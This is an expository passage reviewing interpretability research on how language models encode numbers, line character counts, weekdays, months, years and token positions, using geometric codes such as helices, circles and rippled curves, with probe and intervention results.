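These are the best results across layers, and Štefánik and colleagues chose the most effective α for each setup. More importantly, the vector e contains the correct answer. The experiment shows that the later layers can use a number in sinusoidal form, but not that blurred sinusoids caused the original errors, because inserting the right answer in any form the model can use should also help.

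Another of their experiments avoids this problem because it gives the model no answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, they identified layers after which the probe often lost a correct result it had found one layer earlier, and deleted one of these layers at a time. Accuracy improved in four of six cases. In the one multiplication case that improved, it rose from 90.4 to 92.9 percent, removing about a quarter of the errors. Division errors fell by 27 to 64 percent. This fits the idea that some layers damage a good representation, but deleting a layer also changes much else, and the experiment covers only six cases in one model. In related work on the input side, Kadlčík and colleagues found that the precision of a model's number embeddings explained a large part of its errors in elementary arithmetic, and that aligning the embeddings with the sinusoidal pattern reduced these errors.

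### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose instead that a model represents each decimal digit on its own circle. In this scheme, 47 has a 4 at 144 degrees on one circle and a 7 at 252 degrees on another.

When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of errors affected only one digit. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake when it added fifteen numbers. Llama was also no better at identifying the larger of two numbers when they differed in the hundreds digit than when they differed in the units digit. It was wrong 8 percent of the time for hundreds and 6 percent for units, although numbers that differ in the hundreds digit are much farther apart in value.

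Levy and Geva then trained a probe for each digit to predict its point on the circle. They used 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 for training and the remaining 200 for testing. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. In base 5, they did so 67 and 72 percent of the time, and in no other base did they exceed 16 percent. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

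To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it problems such as 375 + 0 and moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle. This should add 5 to the digit without a carry, so changing the tens digit should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases and came close in about half. This is weak control, although an intervention along a line succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. The circular intervention also required a large change, as they had to multiply the reversed component by 19.

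This digit code is hard to distinguish from the helix. The units circle is identical to the circle of period 10. The tens circle is a stepped version of the circle of period 100. Its angle rises by 36 degrees every ten numbers instead of 3.6 degrees every number. A probe for the tens digit can therefore succeed even if the model has only the smooth circle. If the probe rotates that circle back by 16.2 degrees, the numbers 40 to 49, for example, all lie within 16.2 degrees of the point for a tens digit of 4. The boundary with the neighbouring digits is 18 degrees away, so rounding to the nearest digit's point always gives the right digit. The intervention doesn't distinguish the two codes either, because half a turn of the smooth circle adds 50, which also changes the tens digit by 5.

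The peaks in the Fourier transform are equally ambiguous, because a model could produce them without using rotations. If it learned ten unrelated vectors, one for each last digit, the pattern would repeat every ten numbers. Any such pattern is a sum of a constant and waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Zhou and colleagues found four of these five periods.

Probe errors and addition errors could distinguish the codes. With a noisy smooth circle, a probe should misread the tens digit mainly in numbers that end in 0 or 9, because only these lie close to a boundary. With a real tens circle, the last digit shouldn't affect the probe's error rate. When a model adds 47 and 38 with digit circles, the tens add up to 7, and it needs a carry to reach 8. If it sometimes omitted the carry, its answers would be ten too low mainly when the units add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked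 for this pattern in GPT-J's errors and didn't find it, which favours the smooth circle in that model. Other models may work digit by digit. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that represent a three-digit number as one token.

### A value on a line

The simplest proposal is that language models encode the value of a number linearly, as Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) argue in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They gave two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated very strongly with the true values in every layer. Nonlinear probes did no better, so they conclude that the encoding is linear or nearly so.

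However, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1 percent of the true number. A probe can have a high correlation and still miss this often because the numbers span such a wide range. Their logarithms run from about 3 to 33, so a probe with a typical error of 0.2 would explain more than 99.9 percent of the variance in the logarithms. But that error is about 15 percent of the number itself, so only about one prediction in seventeen would come within 1 percent. Much of the correlation can come from detecting how many digits a number has, and the probes on the earliest layers seemed to detect little else.

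Models seem to use this rough information about size. When Zhu and colleagues shifted Mistral's activations along the probe's direction in layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger answer in 73 percent of cases. They counted any larger answer as a success, so the result shows control over the answer's size but not its exact value.

Another of their experiments supports the digit account. In the problem 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation on one digit of the first number with the activation for a 9. Replacing the 7 this way raised Mistral's answer by 20, from 6912 to 6932, and replacing the other digits also changed the answer in proportion to their place value. But Mistral uses a separate token for every digit, so this reveals little about models that represent a number like 47 with one token.

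### One activation, three descriptions

A residual stream can hold a line, smooth circles and digit circles at the same time, because it adds vectors and has thousands of dimensions to spread them over. The helix combines the line and the smooth circles. For 47, its straight component gives the approximate size that a scalar probe detects, the period-10 circle gives the 7, and the period-100 circle gives enough information to work out the 4. A successful probe for one of these representations is therefore not evidence against the others, and Levy and Geva accept that the models they studied may hold several redundant representations of a number.

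The components also overlap, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. From 0 to 99, the sine of the period-100 circle rises, falls through zero and rises again, so overall it tends to decrease as the value increases. A linear fit on that sine alone explains about 61 percent of the variation in the value. A scalar probe could therefore find a good deal of "linear" information in a code made only of circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that most of the helix's directions in GPT-J were nearly perpendicular, but that the straight component and this sine were not. This overlap may be why removing the straight component had so little effect in the patching test.

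The stronger versions of the three accounts do conflict. The nine-term polynomial recovered less than half as much of the effect as the helix. It includes a straight line as a special case, so it should have matched the helix if GPT-J's activations held only a value on a line. GPT-J's errors also show no sign of the carry that a pure digit code would need. A helix with exactly four circles can't be the whole code either, given what it misses in multiplication and division.

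The studies also examined different models and number ranges, so the evidence that all three descriptions apply to a single model is weaker than it seems. The strongest evidence is for Mistral 7B, where one study found digit circles and another found a line, and for the closely related Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, where studies found digit circles in one and a helix in the other.

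## How do language models encode position, counts and time?

Language models usually encode a count, a date or a position on a single curve that passes through each value once. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a circle. For quantities with a beginning and an end, such as years or the number of characters in a line, it stays open and ripples through several dimensions. Only the code for numbers combines several independent periods, as a set of grid modules does.

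### Counting the characters in a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A model that continues such text has to predict where each line ends, although its input doesn't include the number of characters in each token. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model gave high probability to line breaks in the right places at every width.

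In one of their examples, the implied line width is 50 characters and the current line contains 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, counting the space before it and the full stop after it. It doesn't fit, so the model should predict a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues began with dictionary learning, in which a second network learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Ten features in the model's early layers tracked the character count. Each was active over one range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. For most counts, two features were active at once.

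These features each cover part of one curve. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA, six directions captured 95 percent of the variance among the averages. The curve looks like a helix in the first three dimensions and twists in a more complicated way in the other three. Activations rebuilt from the ten features alone trace almost the same curve. The curve is far from straight, even though a scalar probe predicts the count well.

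Two interventions by Gurnee and colleagues show that the model uses this curve. Setting the six-dimensional part of the activation to zero made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but hardly affected them elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for a different count. Making this change in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

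Several attention heads build the curve together. Each head in the first layer estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output moves along an almost straight ray, but the heads respond at different distances from the line break, so their outputs add up to a curve. The five most important heads in the first layer account for 93 percent of the variance in the count, and eleven heads across two layers account for 97 percent.

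Because these heads measure from the previous line break, other delimiters can disrupt this measurement. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters "@@", which mark the start of a changed passage in some code files, into the "aluminum" prompt. The heads shifted some of their attention to the new characters, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

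### Comparing the count with the line width

The model also has to compare the count with the width of earlier lines, which it represents on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. An attention head decides how much to attend to an earlier token by computing a score. If v(i) is the vector for a count of i at the current token and u(k) is the vector for a width of k at an earlier line break, the score is

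v(i)ᵀ M u(k),

where the matrix M comes from the head's learned weights. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose matrix rotates one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Such a head attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

In the simplest case, counts and widths both lie on one circle of period T. A rotation can then turn the score for count i and line width k into cos(2π(k − i − ε)/T), which is highest when the line has ε characters left. The same rotation matrix works for every count, just as one matrix can shift a grid code by one step from any position.

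A straight line doesn't allow this. If i and k were encoded as positions along a straight line, the score would be proportional to their product, which rises steadily with i and has no peak near the end of the line of text. Adding a constant coordinate makes the encoding easy to shift, but for any given width the score still changes with i at a constant rate.

One boundary head can't measure the remaining space by itself. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs traces an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. Intervening on those two dimensions changed the predicted line break.

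Late in the network, the remaining space on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues used this boundary as a classifier on real data, it ranked a true line break above another token 91 percent of the time.

### Why a straight line has poor resolution

Gurnee and colleagues also explain why the count takes up more than one dimension. Suppose the counts from 1 to 150 lay along a ray from the origin, with a distance δ between neighbours. The vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and such a large range of lengths causes problems in a transformer. Reducing δ would shorten the vectors, but noise would then make neighbouring counts, such as 41 and 42, hard to tell apart.

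Normalization makes this worse because transformer layers rescale their input to a standard length before using it, so a vector's direction matters much more than its length. Points along a straight line that misses the origin do lie in different directions from the origin, but those directions span only 180 degrees even if the line is infinitely long. With 150 counts on the line, neighbours would be at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average.

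A full circle doubles the angle between neighbouring counts to 2.4 degrees, and more dimensions can increase it further. With three equally strong Fourier features that complete one, two and three turns over the 150 counts, all the vectors have the same length and neighbouring counts are 5.2 degrees apart. The same gain in path length made Cotteret and colleagues' memory network more precise, and again the curve doesn't have to repeat.

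By the same argument, a smaller range should need fewer dimensions. This fits the results for the remaining space in a line, which Gurnee and colleagues tracked only below 40 characters. It needed two dimensions instead of six. Even with the curve, the early layers don't have single-character precision. A classifier probe with one class per count, trained on activations after layer 1, had a typical error of five characters. Over the next few layers, the representation becomes more precise and the curve bends more tightly.

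### Where the ripples come from

Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those for its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with 150 dimensions, where each count can have its own direction that overlaps a little with those of its neighbours. Ripples appear when the same pattern of similarity has to fit into far fewer dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues demonstrate this with values on a circle, which has no ends to complicate matters. The desired similarity between two values depends only on the angle θ between them and has a narrow peak at zero. Any such pattern is a sum of cosine waves, and the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest waves, which here are the longest. For a very narrow peak and five dimensions, a constant and two waves remain:

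similarity = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5.

The similarity is 1 when θ is zero, falls to 0 at 72 degrees and to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then climbs to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. Engineers call such rebounds ringing, and Gurnee and colleagues found them in Haiku's average activations, its features and the weights of their probes. The ripples are the bends in the curve that correspond to this ringing.

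Ripples also form without explicit Fourier analysis. In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others, and the points settled into a rippled loop. In three dimensions, the loop looks like the seam of a baseball.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive similar curves from the statistics of text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. They prove that simple word-embedding models, which learn only from such co-occurrences, will then place the months on a closed curve made of sine waves. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the wave that completes n turns over the cycle has an amplitude proportional to

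1/√(1 + π²σ²n²),

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The single-turn wave is therefore the strongest and produces the circle, while the weaker waves with more turns produce the ripples. For sequences with two ends, such as years, the same reasoning gives an open rippled curve. The predictions matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

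This explanation suits months and years better than character counts. The names of months occur in text, but a line's character count usually doesn't, so the model has to compute it. The code for character counts more plausibly arises from the need to keep many values apart in few dimensions.

### The same task in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tried to reproduce the result in models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The GPT-2 models predicted a line break where one belonged 12 to 20 percent of the time, and the Gemma 2 models did so 71 to 78 percent of the time. Pythia-410m reached 64 percent with about a quarter as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, which reached 20 percent, so size was not decisive. T-Tech suspects that differences in training data matter more.

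The models that did well also had smooth curves for the character count. Three directions captured 94 to 98 percent of the variance among their average activations, so the curves had weaker ripples than Haiku's. In the plane of the first two directions, the curves for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B completed one turn in about 155 characters, almost exactly the width of a line. Dictionary features in the Llama and Gemma models again responded to limited ranges of counts. The count was easiest to read somewhat later than in Haiku, between layers 3 and 18 depending on the model.

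This is a partial replication. T-Tech didn't intervene on the curves, so the results show that the models represent the count but not that they use it. Every line was also 150 characters wide, so the number of characters so far determines the number remaining, and the curve could represent either. Varying the width, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would distinguish the two possibilities.

### Circles for weekdays and months

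Weekdays and months are cyclic, so a circle can represent each set without ambiguity. Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping similar dictionary features in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic.

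For the causal test, they fitted a linear map from the top five PCA directions to a circle on which each weekday has its own angle. They then moved the activation on a weekday such as "Monday" to another day's point on the circle. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, because it might also carry information about the day. In early layers, this intervention changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, and it usually had a larger effect than replacing all five PCA directions.

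Further tests in Mistral used points well inside and outside the circle. The answer depended mostly on the angle, which suggests that the later layers use the angle to determine the day.

The arithmetic need not take place on the circle, since Llama 3.1 8B adds months as if they were ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues found that the model first represents the months on a circle, and represents the result on a circle again in late layers. This is compatible with the results of Engels and colleagues, because moving a point on the circle will change the answer if the circle supplies the input to the addition.

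### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A circle could also represent times between one day and the next. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time as continuous, although the weekdays form seven separate clusters.

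*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) seemed to strengthen the case. The researchers fitted smooth curves through the average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation along the weekday curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours.

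More recent experiments favour seven separate states. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts for early and late times but found them small, at most 6.3 degrees for explicit clock times, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring weekdays. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In Llama 3.1 8B, 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

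Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation on "Wednesday" halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than about a minute. They also pushed the activation by the same amount in the direction that separates late from early times, after removing any part of that direction along the circle. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

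The gaps between days don't seem to represent uncertainty about the day either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed close to the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. Activations from natural text also didn't fill the gaps. Different contexts mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating the circle.

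The smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues saw depend on the layer. They moved activations at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues did the same at layer 2, the output barely changed near each weekday but changed rapidly in between. This is partly because weekdays are separate output tokens, but some of the pattern remained when they excluded those tokens. Their hour-prediction experiment is stronger evidence because it directly tests whether the circle represents time of day.

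A smooth curve drawn through a few points can therefore suggest values that the model doesn't represent. This risk is smaller for character counts, where the curve passes through 150 measured averages. It also doesn't undermine the causal tests on the weekday circle, most of which only moved activations from one weekday's point to another's.

### Curves for years, dates and colours

The shape of a curve is easier to see with more values than the seven weekdays. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, examined the years 1900 to 1999 at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The years lie almost perfectly in order along an open curve that bends through three dimensions. Recent years are farther apart than early ones, and distances along the curve closely match differences in the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2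 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

In an OpenAI model that turns whole texts into vectors for uses such as search, the 365 dates form a loop in calendar order, and colours form a loop in the order of hues on a colour wheel. Because the model represents whole texts, these results are weaker evidence of what happens inside a language model. The loops also bend through a third dimension. Modell and colleagues found similar bends, which are hard to see in a two-dimensional plot, in the weekday and month circles of Mistral 7B.

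They suggest that the extra dimensions of a rippled curve could make more computations easy as well as keep values apart. A layer takes weighted sums of its input. If a value x lies on a simple arc, a weighted sum can recover x but few other functions of it. If the curve also has directions for x² and x³, a weighted sum can produce any cubic function of x.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, looked for geometric shapes in the activations of several families of language models. For each of seven candidate shapes, they searched for a linear projection in which the distances between activations matched those of the shape. Circles fitted dates best in almost every model. Durations, from one day to four years, fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, but the durations in the prompts were spaced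 that way too, which may have influenced the result. The scores for different shapes were often close, so the best fit doesn't rule out the others.

The shape also depended on the task. When the prompt asked which person was born in a particular season, the dates formed separate clusters at the last token instead of a circle. In Llama 3.2 3B, Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the few dimensions that held the date or time. Accuracy fell even when they disturbed only two of these dimensions, whereas noise in random sets of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

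### The position helix in GPT-2

GPT-2's code for token position was an early example of a winding code in a language model. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of the 1,024 possible positions in a prompt and adds it to the embedding of the token at that position. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) applied PCA to these vectors. In GPT-2 small, three dimensions explained about 90 percent of their variance, and the positions formed a helix. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia examined had a clear helix.

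Yedidia did not explain the cause, but readers' comments on the post anticipated two arguments that Gurnee and colleagues later made. The first is that on a helix, the same rotation and shift can find the token a fixed number of places back from any position. The second is that a long curve has to wind to keep neighbouring positions apart while staying near the origin. Gibson (2025) found that the vectors vary only moderately in length after the first 100 positions. This fits the second argument, because normalization would erase much of any information in their lengths.

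GPT-2 small doesn't depend on every detail of the helix. Its output hardly changes if each run of ten neighbouring positions shares one averaged position vector, because later attention heads can recover the order of tokens in other ways. The helix is mostly of historical interest, since modern models no longer add position vectors of this kind.

### Place cells or grid modules?

The codes fall into three groups:

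| Quantity | Where researchers found it | Kind of code |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays and months | GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | One circle |
| Dates and hues | OpenAI text embeddings | One circle with ripples |
| Years | GPT-2 small | One rippled curve |
| Characters in a line | Claude 3.5 Haiku, several open models | One rippled curve |
| Token position | GPT-2 | One rippled curve |
| Numbers | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Several periods at once |

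The position helix is the hardest to classify because it winds like a periodic code, but its three main dimensions have room for only one Fourier feature and one further component, so it can't encode several periods. Gurnee and colleagues also count it as an early example of a rippled curve.

A single circle is like the ring of cells that tracks the direction of an animal's head. Its one period covers every value, so it doesn't need a second period to resolve ambiguity. Grid modules and the number code have short periods that repeat many times within the range, which makes distant values look alike. If the four periods of the number helix are equally strong, the similarity between the vectors for 47 and 57 is 0.95, compared with 0.28 for 47 and 48.

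On a rippled curve, by contrast, the closest values are the most similar. The curve also has several Fourier periods, but the longest spans roughly the whole range and the shorter ones mainly sharpen a single peak. The ringing makes some distant values slightly similar, but never nearly as similar as neighbours. The character count is therefore a compressed unimodal code.

Gurnee and colleagues compare their ten features to place cells on a one-dimensional track, because each responds within one range of counts. They compare the features for remaining space to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall. Dictionary learning could account for part of the resemblance to place cells, since it favours descriptions with few active features and so tends to cut a smooth curve into short pieces. But dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar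 ranges. The single peak in similarity is stronger evidence of the resemblance, because it appears in the average activations before any dictionary divides them into features.

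## Does a periodic pattern show that the model uses a periodic code?

A Fourier peak in a model's number embeddings shows only that numbers with different remainders have different embeddings on average, not that the model uses a periodic code. A list of how often each number appears in text has the same peaks, so they can occur without any computation that uses them. Better evidence has to show that the remainder can be read from the activation for an individual number, that changing the code changes the output as predicted, and that a later part of the network reads the code.

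### Peaks without readable remainders

Fu and colleagues looked for periodicity by putting a model's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in order and applying a Fourier transform along the sequence. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined. The systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector.

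The same peaks appeared in the counts of number tokens in the training text itself. Multiples of 5 and 10 are presumably more common than their neighbours, so the counts rise and fall with the last digit. An embedding that reflected only how common a token is would have the same peaks. This may partly explain why Štefánik and colleagues found the same strong frequencies in different models, since the models all learned from text in which people write numbers in similar ways.

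Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear classifier probe could recover the remainder of a number from its embedding. They trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. One was a transformer, one was an LSTM (long short-term memory network, an older recurrent design), and one was a Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects the accuracy for guessing:

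κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

As a percentage, κ is 0 at chance and 100 for a perfect probe.

| System | κ for period 2 | κ for period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Token frequency alone | Near 0 | Near 0 |

A κ of 85 for period 10 means the probe gets the last digit right for about 87 percent of the numbers. The probe can recover almost nothing about the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings, although their Fourier power at period 10 is larger than the transformer's.

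### Why a peak is not enough

The numbers from 0 to 999 fall into ten classes by their last digit, and each class has an average embedding. Fu and colleagues prove that the total Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics (periods 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on) depends only on how far these ten averages lie from the overall average, not on how widely the hundred embeddings in each class scatter around their own average. Their theorem has two parts, one about embeddings with no power at a period and one about embeddings with a great deal.

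If the power is zero, all the class averages coincide and, according to the theorem, a linear probe can't do better than chance. For example, suppose a model stores numbers only on a circle of period 10, and a probe has to find the remainder modulo 5. The class for remainder 3 contains numbers ending in 3 and in 8, which lie opposite each other on the circle, so their average is at the centre, as are the averages of the other four classes. A probe fitted by logistic regression would learn nothing, even though a number's position on the circle determines its last digit and therefore its remainder modulo 5. The theorem's wording is slightly too strong, because weights chosen by hand could classify five of the ten last digits correctly, whereas guessing would get two, but logistic regression doesn't find those weights.

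This could explain why the transformer's κ was 85.4 for the remainder modulo 10 but only 63.5 for the remainder modulo 5, even though the last digit determines both remainders.

The second part of the theorem says that the power can be as large as you like while every linear classifier stays close to chance. The proof splits each number n into its last digit r and the number m formed by its other digits, so 47 has r = 7 and m = 4. It then places n on a line at

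e(n) = Ar + Bm.

Every class contains each m from 0 to 99 exactly once, so the second term shifts all ten averages equally. The distances between them depend only on A, and so does the power at period 10. B controls the spread within each class. With A = 1, three values of B give very different results:

| B | Position of 47 | Power at period 10 relative to neighbouring periods | Best linear accuracy |
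|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.04 | About a million times | 100% |
| 1 | 11 | About 100 times | 10.9% |
| 10 | 47 | About equal | 10.9% |

In the first row, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.99, and those ending in 8 start at 8, so a classifier can separate them easily. In the second row, 47 lands on the same point as 38 and 110, and no classifier can tell them apart. The third row is the ordinary number line. A number's position on it determines the last digit exactly, but a linear classifier with ten classes can only cut the line into ten stretches, and long stretches contain every last digit equally often.

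The published proof uses values of B above 9A, where the power at period 10 hardly stands out from its surroundings, so we can conclude little from it alone about prominent peaks. In the second row, the peak is very prominent, and a linear classifier still fails.

Spread within a class does this damage only if it lies in the same directions as the differences between classes. In the proof, both terms lie on one line. On their project's web page, Fu and colleagues instead describe the terms as lying on independent axes, but a probe could then ignore the second axis and read the remainder from the first. To measure the problem in real embeddings, they looked for the direction with the highest ratio of variation between classes to variation within them. For period 10, this ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer.

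### What the training text has to contain

Fu and colleagues also trained the same transformer under several restrictions on what it could learn about numbers. In some runs, they limited how many number tokens the model could process together, or cut the text into short windows. In another, they replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from other documents, which kept realistic number sequences but broke their connection with the surrounding words. In the most severe version, they replaced every number with an independent random draw, preserving only the overall frequencies of the numbers.

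| Training condition | κ for period 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled at random | Near 0 |

The Fourier peaks were nearly identical in all of these runs, so token frequencies are enough to produce them. Readable remainders, however, depend on the contexts in which numbers occur. The words around a number and other numbers nearby both help make its remainders readable. The table can't fully separate these two influences, because a model given one number at a time also gets less of the surrounding text.

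Readable remainders may also help with later learning. When Fu and colleagues trained two of these models further on addition, the one first trained on the original text improved much faster than the one first trained on resampled numbers. But resampling also removes all other information about numbers in the text, so the difference may not come from the remainders.

### Architecture, optimizer and modulus

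Gated DeltaNet and another recurrent network, Mamba-2, did almost as well as the transformer, so the LSTM's failure isn't a general weakness of recurrent networks. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 didn't help, but adding residual connections did. With these, each layer added to a running vector instead of replacing it, and κ rose from chance to 85 for period 2 and 39 for period 10. Two classical word-embedding methods trained on the same text reached a κ of 27 and 29 for period 10.

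The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, had a smaller effect that varied with the architecture. In the transformer, κ for period 10 was 85.4 with the recent optimizer Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. It was also higher with Muon in Gated DeltaNet (77.8 versus 69.7), but higher with AdamW in Mamba-2 (80.1 versus 76.7). The spectra looked much the same in all cases.

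In these small models, remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance under every condition, and the remainder modulo 4 was partly readable, with a κ of 34.9. The larger GPT-2 XL is also at chance for modulo 3, 7 and 9. Llama 3 8B reaches 99.8 for modulo 3 but is at chance for modulo 7. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reaches 98.8 for modulo 3, 84.4 for modulo 7 and 92.0 for modulo 9. Models therefore learn the decimal periods first and most reliably, but at least one very large model has others as well.

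### Addition in other bases

Training on arithmetic alone can also make remainders readable, if the numbers take more than one token. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. To add 1,958 and 2,067, the model has to output 025 as the last token, because 958 and 67 make 1,025 and the 1 carries into the previous token. Each output token is a sum modulo 1000, with a possible carry. The model uses the same vectors for reading and writing tokens, so this task shapes the embeddings directly. With either optimizer, the peaks appeared at the expected periods, and the probes were almost perfect for periods 2, 5 and 10.

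When every number and every sum fitted into one token, no sum wrapped round and the results were inconsistent. The models trained with Muon had peaks at unrelated periods, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run learned to solve new sums and another never did. In a further comparison, where the same six-digit sums were split into tokens in two ways, the remainders became readable with three-digit tokens but not when most numbers were single tokens.

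To see whether periods 2, 5 and 10 come from the decimal system, Fu and colleagues repeated the six-digit task in other bases:

| Base | Remainders that became readable |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5, 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5, 15 |
| 16 | None |

They explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent additions modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into independent additions modulo 3 and 5. Addition modulo 16 has no such split because 16 is a power of 2.

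The comparison of bases 10 and 15 is good evidence that the numeral system sets the periods. The explanation for base 16 is less secure. In any base, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether its two terms are odd or even, so a network could still have computed this separately in base 16. Bases 9 and 12 would be a useful test. If the explanation is right, base 12 should behave like bases 10 and 15 because it is 3 × 4, and base 9 should fail like base 16.

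### Circles from word counts

Months raise the same question in a different form, because the word embeddings that Karkada and colleagues studied form a month circle from co-occurrence counts alone. For two words x and y, let P_xy be how often they occur near each other, and P_x and P_y how often each occurs at all. The embeddings then depend on

M_xy = (P_xy − P_x P_y) / [½(P_xy + P_x P_y)],

which is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Training approximately finds the few patterns that account for most of the table of these values.

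For months, each row of the table is roughly the row above shifted one place, and the main patterns in such a table are always sine waves. These embeddings have no layers that could add six months to August, so their circle can't have arisen from its usefulness for arithmetic.

The circle appears even without information about how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence value for every pair of months to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the months' order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

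Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend this reasoning from the calendar to other symmetries and test it on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. They used counts of which chords occur near each other to predict that the major and minor chords would lie on interleaved circles. The predicted positions matched the actual embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

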